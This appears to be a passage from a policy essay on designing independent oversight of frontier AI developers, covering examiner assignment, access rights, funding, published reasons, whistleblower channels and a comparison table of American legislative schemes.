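Several overseers are also harder for an industry or a president to control than one. If each of three overseers has a 30% chance of missing or hiding a fault, and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all three fail is only 2.7%. But they will often make the same mistake if they all rely on information from the developer. Adding overseers also increases delays and wrongful refusals. If each of the three can block a model and wrongly blocks 10% of safe ones, together they will block about 27% of safe models, again assuming their mistakes are unrelated.

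Under the FRONTIER Act, both federal officials and state attorneys general could enforce the federal law, but states couldn't add audit or reporting duties of their own. The Secretary of Commerce alone would decide whether to issue emergency orders. This would protect developers from conflicting orders, but a president who wanted to protect one developer would have to persuade only one official.

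### Assigning auditors centrally

When a central body assigns auditors, a developer can't reward a lenient one with more work. Gujarat combined central assignment with central payment and repeat checks, which cut false passes by about 80%.

In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Senator Al Franken under which a board would have chosen the credit rating agency that gave a complex security its first rating. The final law replaced the amendment with a study, and borrowers still choose who rates them. Opponents argued that agencies sure of getting assignments would have less reason to do good work. A board could address this concern by giving more work to the agencies whose ratings proved more accurate.

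Finding enough AI examiners would be a bigger problem. If only three people have the skills and security clearances, developers can cultivate all of them. Whoever assigns the examiners could also send the harshest one to a company the president dislikes. Assigning examiners at random would prevent this, provided that politicians couldn't remove qualified examiners from the list.

### Separating standards, testing and investigation

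An organisation that writes a standard has a reason not to find flaws in it. American aviation partly avoids this problem because the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, has been independent of the Transportation Department since 1975. In September 2019 the board criticised the assumptions about pilots' reactions behind the FAA's approval of the 737 MAX. It could do this without criticising its own work, but it couldn't order the FAA to change anything.

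Specialists at the Council on Foreign Relations propose dividing AI oversight among separately funded organisations. Some would write safety standards and others would evaluate models, while an engineering body such as MLCommons could maintain the shared testing tools.

Separation can leave gaps, however. The people who write standards may demand measurements that nobody can make, and each organisation can blame the others after an accident. Separation also spreads a very small number of experts across several employers.

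### A legal right of access

The FRONTIER Act would give examiners of very large developers a right to timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems, so they would not depend on a developer's goodwill. Developers could impose only reasonable and narrowly tailored security rules, and examiners would have to report any important limits on what they saw.

The annual compliance auditors would have weaker rights. A developer could stop them from taking notes, copying documents or removing anything from its offices, and the bill doesn't require these limits to be reasonable. An auditor who can't keep evidence will find it hard to defend a critical report.

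Even full access helps only if examiners know what to look for. The FAA could have demanded Boeing's simulator result if it had known about it. A right of access therefore works better if companies must also disclose every serious test result. Access also increases the risk of leaks, since each outsider who can inspect a model is another person a spy could recruit.

### Money, terms and allies

Protection against dismissal is the traditional way to insulate a regulator, but after *Trump v. Slaughter* it is mostly unavailable for American agencies that issue binding orders. In 2010 the law professor Rachel Barkow argued that this protection was never enough, because an agency's independence also depends on things like its source of money, its relationship with other agencies, and its power to produce and publish information.

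The FRONTIER Act does little to protect the office that would enforce it. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary. Developers' fees would cover only the cost of registration, so the rest of the office's budget would depend on Congress. Developers would pay the private examiners directly, so those examiners would be safer from budget cuts than the officials who check them.

A regulator with powerful supporters is harder to dismantle. *Virtuous Capture* argues that when strong interests block a justified rule, legislators can create new groups that will profit from regulation and later fight for it. It explains rules on air bags, toxic waste and climate change this way. An AI law could do the same by creating a market for model audits, since the auditors would lobby against repeal. But they would have less reason to support strict checks on their own work.

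### Published reasons and whistleblowers

An official who has to publish her reasons will find it harder to do a quiet favour for a company or a politician. The regulator should publish the reasons itself, because companies tend to leave out the worst parts. In 2015 Peter Lurie and colleagues, most of them at the FDA, checked companies' public announcements against 61 letters in which the agency had declined to approve their drugs. The announcements included only 14% of the statements in the letters.

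Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have to justify each redaction in the published copy of an examiner's report, and the Under Secretary would review any redaction that a federal or state attorney general challenged. But members of the public couldn't obtain the full reports under freedom of information law. Some secrecy is necessary, because a detailed report could teach criminals how to misuse a model or help a developer train its next model to pass the examination.

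The bill would also require the Secretary of Commerce to explain an emergency order in writing. If Commerce had published methods for judging the risk, the Secretary would have to apply them and include the results. These rules would make an unexplained order like the one against Fable 5 much harder to issue. But the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office mentions no duty to explain a decision not to act. Congress could require the Secretary to publish reasons whenever an examiner warns of an imminent catastrophe and the Secretary does not act.

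Whistleblowers can reveal what a company has hidden from its regulator. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than auditors or the SEC did. In health care, where the law lets whistleblowers claim a share of money recovered for the government, employees exposed 41%. In most cases where the employee's name became known, the company fired them, pushed them out or changed their duties.

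The FRONTIER Act would set up a confidential channel for anyone to report a serious incident. Officials would have to review reports from developers but could ignore those from the public, which presumably includes a developer's employees. The official summary lists no protection against retaliation, though California's SB 53 does protect staff who report catastrophic risks. Such channels attract some mistaken and malicious reports that take time to investigate, but Boeing's simulator result might have reached the FAA through one.

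### How current designs score

The table scores the main American schemes. "Government review" means the American AI Security Act, under which the National Security Agency would examine models. The California column combines SB 53 with SB 813 and AB 1405 as they stood in 2025.

| Feature | FRONTIER Act | Government review | Standards Body | Illinois | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third party can see reports and sue | Partly, through state attorneys general | No | Unsettled | Unclear | No |
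| Developer can't choose its examiner | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Someone checks the examiners | Partly; repeat assessments are optional | Unclear | Only if a federal agency supervises it | Unclear | Partly |
| Separate bodies write standards and test | Partly | No | No | Partly; developers write their own frameworks | Partly |
| Legal right of access | Yes | Yes | Unsettled | Unclear | No; certification is optional |
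| Money safe from politicians | Only for private examiners | No | Probably, if industry pays | Yes, for auditors | Yes, for private examiners |
| Published reasons | Partly, with redactions | Unlikely, given secrecy | Unsettled | Partly | Partly |
| Whistleblower channel | Partly; no listed protection | Unclear | Unsettled | Unclear | Yes |
| Overlapping overseers | Partly | No | Unsettled | Yes, with other states | Yes, with other states |

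Only government review and the Standards Body would take the choice of examiner away from developers. Government review would give that choice to an agency whose leaders the president can fire at will, while the Standards Body would probably depend on industry funding. The FRONTIER Act at least partly includes most of the features, and Congress could improve it without replacing it. Random assignment of examiners and mandatory repeat assessments would improve it most, because the bill now relies on private examiners to report honestly on the companies that hire them.

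### Independence, accountability and expertise

Most ways to insulate a regulator from politicians also make it less accountable to voters. Central banks are the best-studied case. In 1993 Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation, with no measurable loss of growth. The independence may not be the cause, because countries that dislike inflation may be more willing to create independent banks. Voters can also judge a central bank by the monthly inflation rate, but they have no comparable figure for the safety of AI models, so an insulated AI regulator could be wrong for years before anyone could prove it.

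Distance from industry also has drawbacks. Reiss (2012) argues that a close relationship with industry can help regulators avoid harmful side effects. Critics should therefore ask when closeness serves the public, which she considers an empirical question. An AI examiner who talks to developers every day is at risk of cultural capture, but one who never talks to them may miss a danger that any of their engineers could explain.

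Legislators can reduce both conflicts by dividing the work. Developers' engineers could help build tests and explain results, but not choose examiners or decide what counts as a pass. Elected politicians could set the acceptable level of risk, but not decide whether a particular company had stayed within it.

The governor of Canada's independent central bank resigned in 1961 after a bitter dispute with the government over policy. A 1967 law lets the finance minister overrule the bank, but only through a specific written order that the minister must publish. No minister has ever issued one. Congress could try a similar rule for AI by requiring the president to publish any instruction about a particular model. Such a rule might survive *Slaughter*, since it wouldn't limit whom the president can dismiss. But it wouldn't stop a president from giving instructions by telephone, as Nixon did in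 the ITT case, unless an official was willing to reveal the call.
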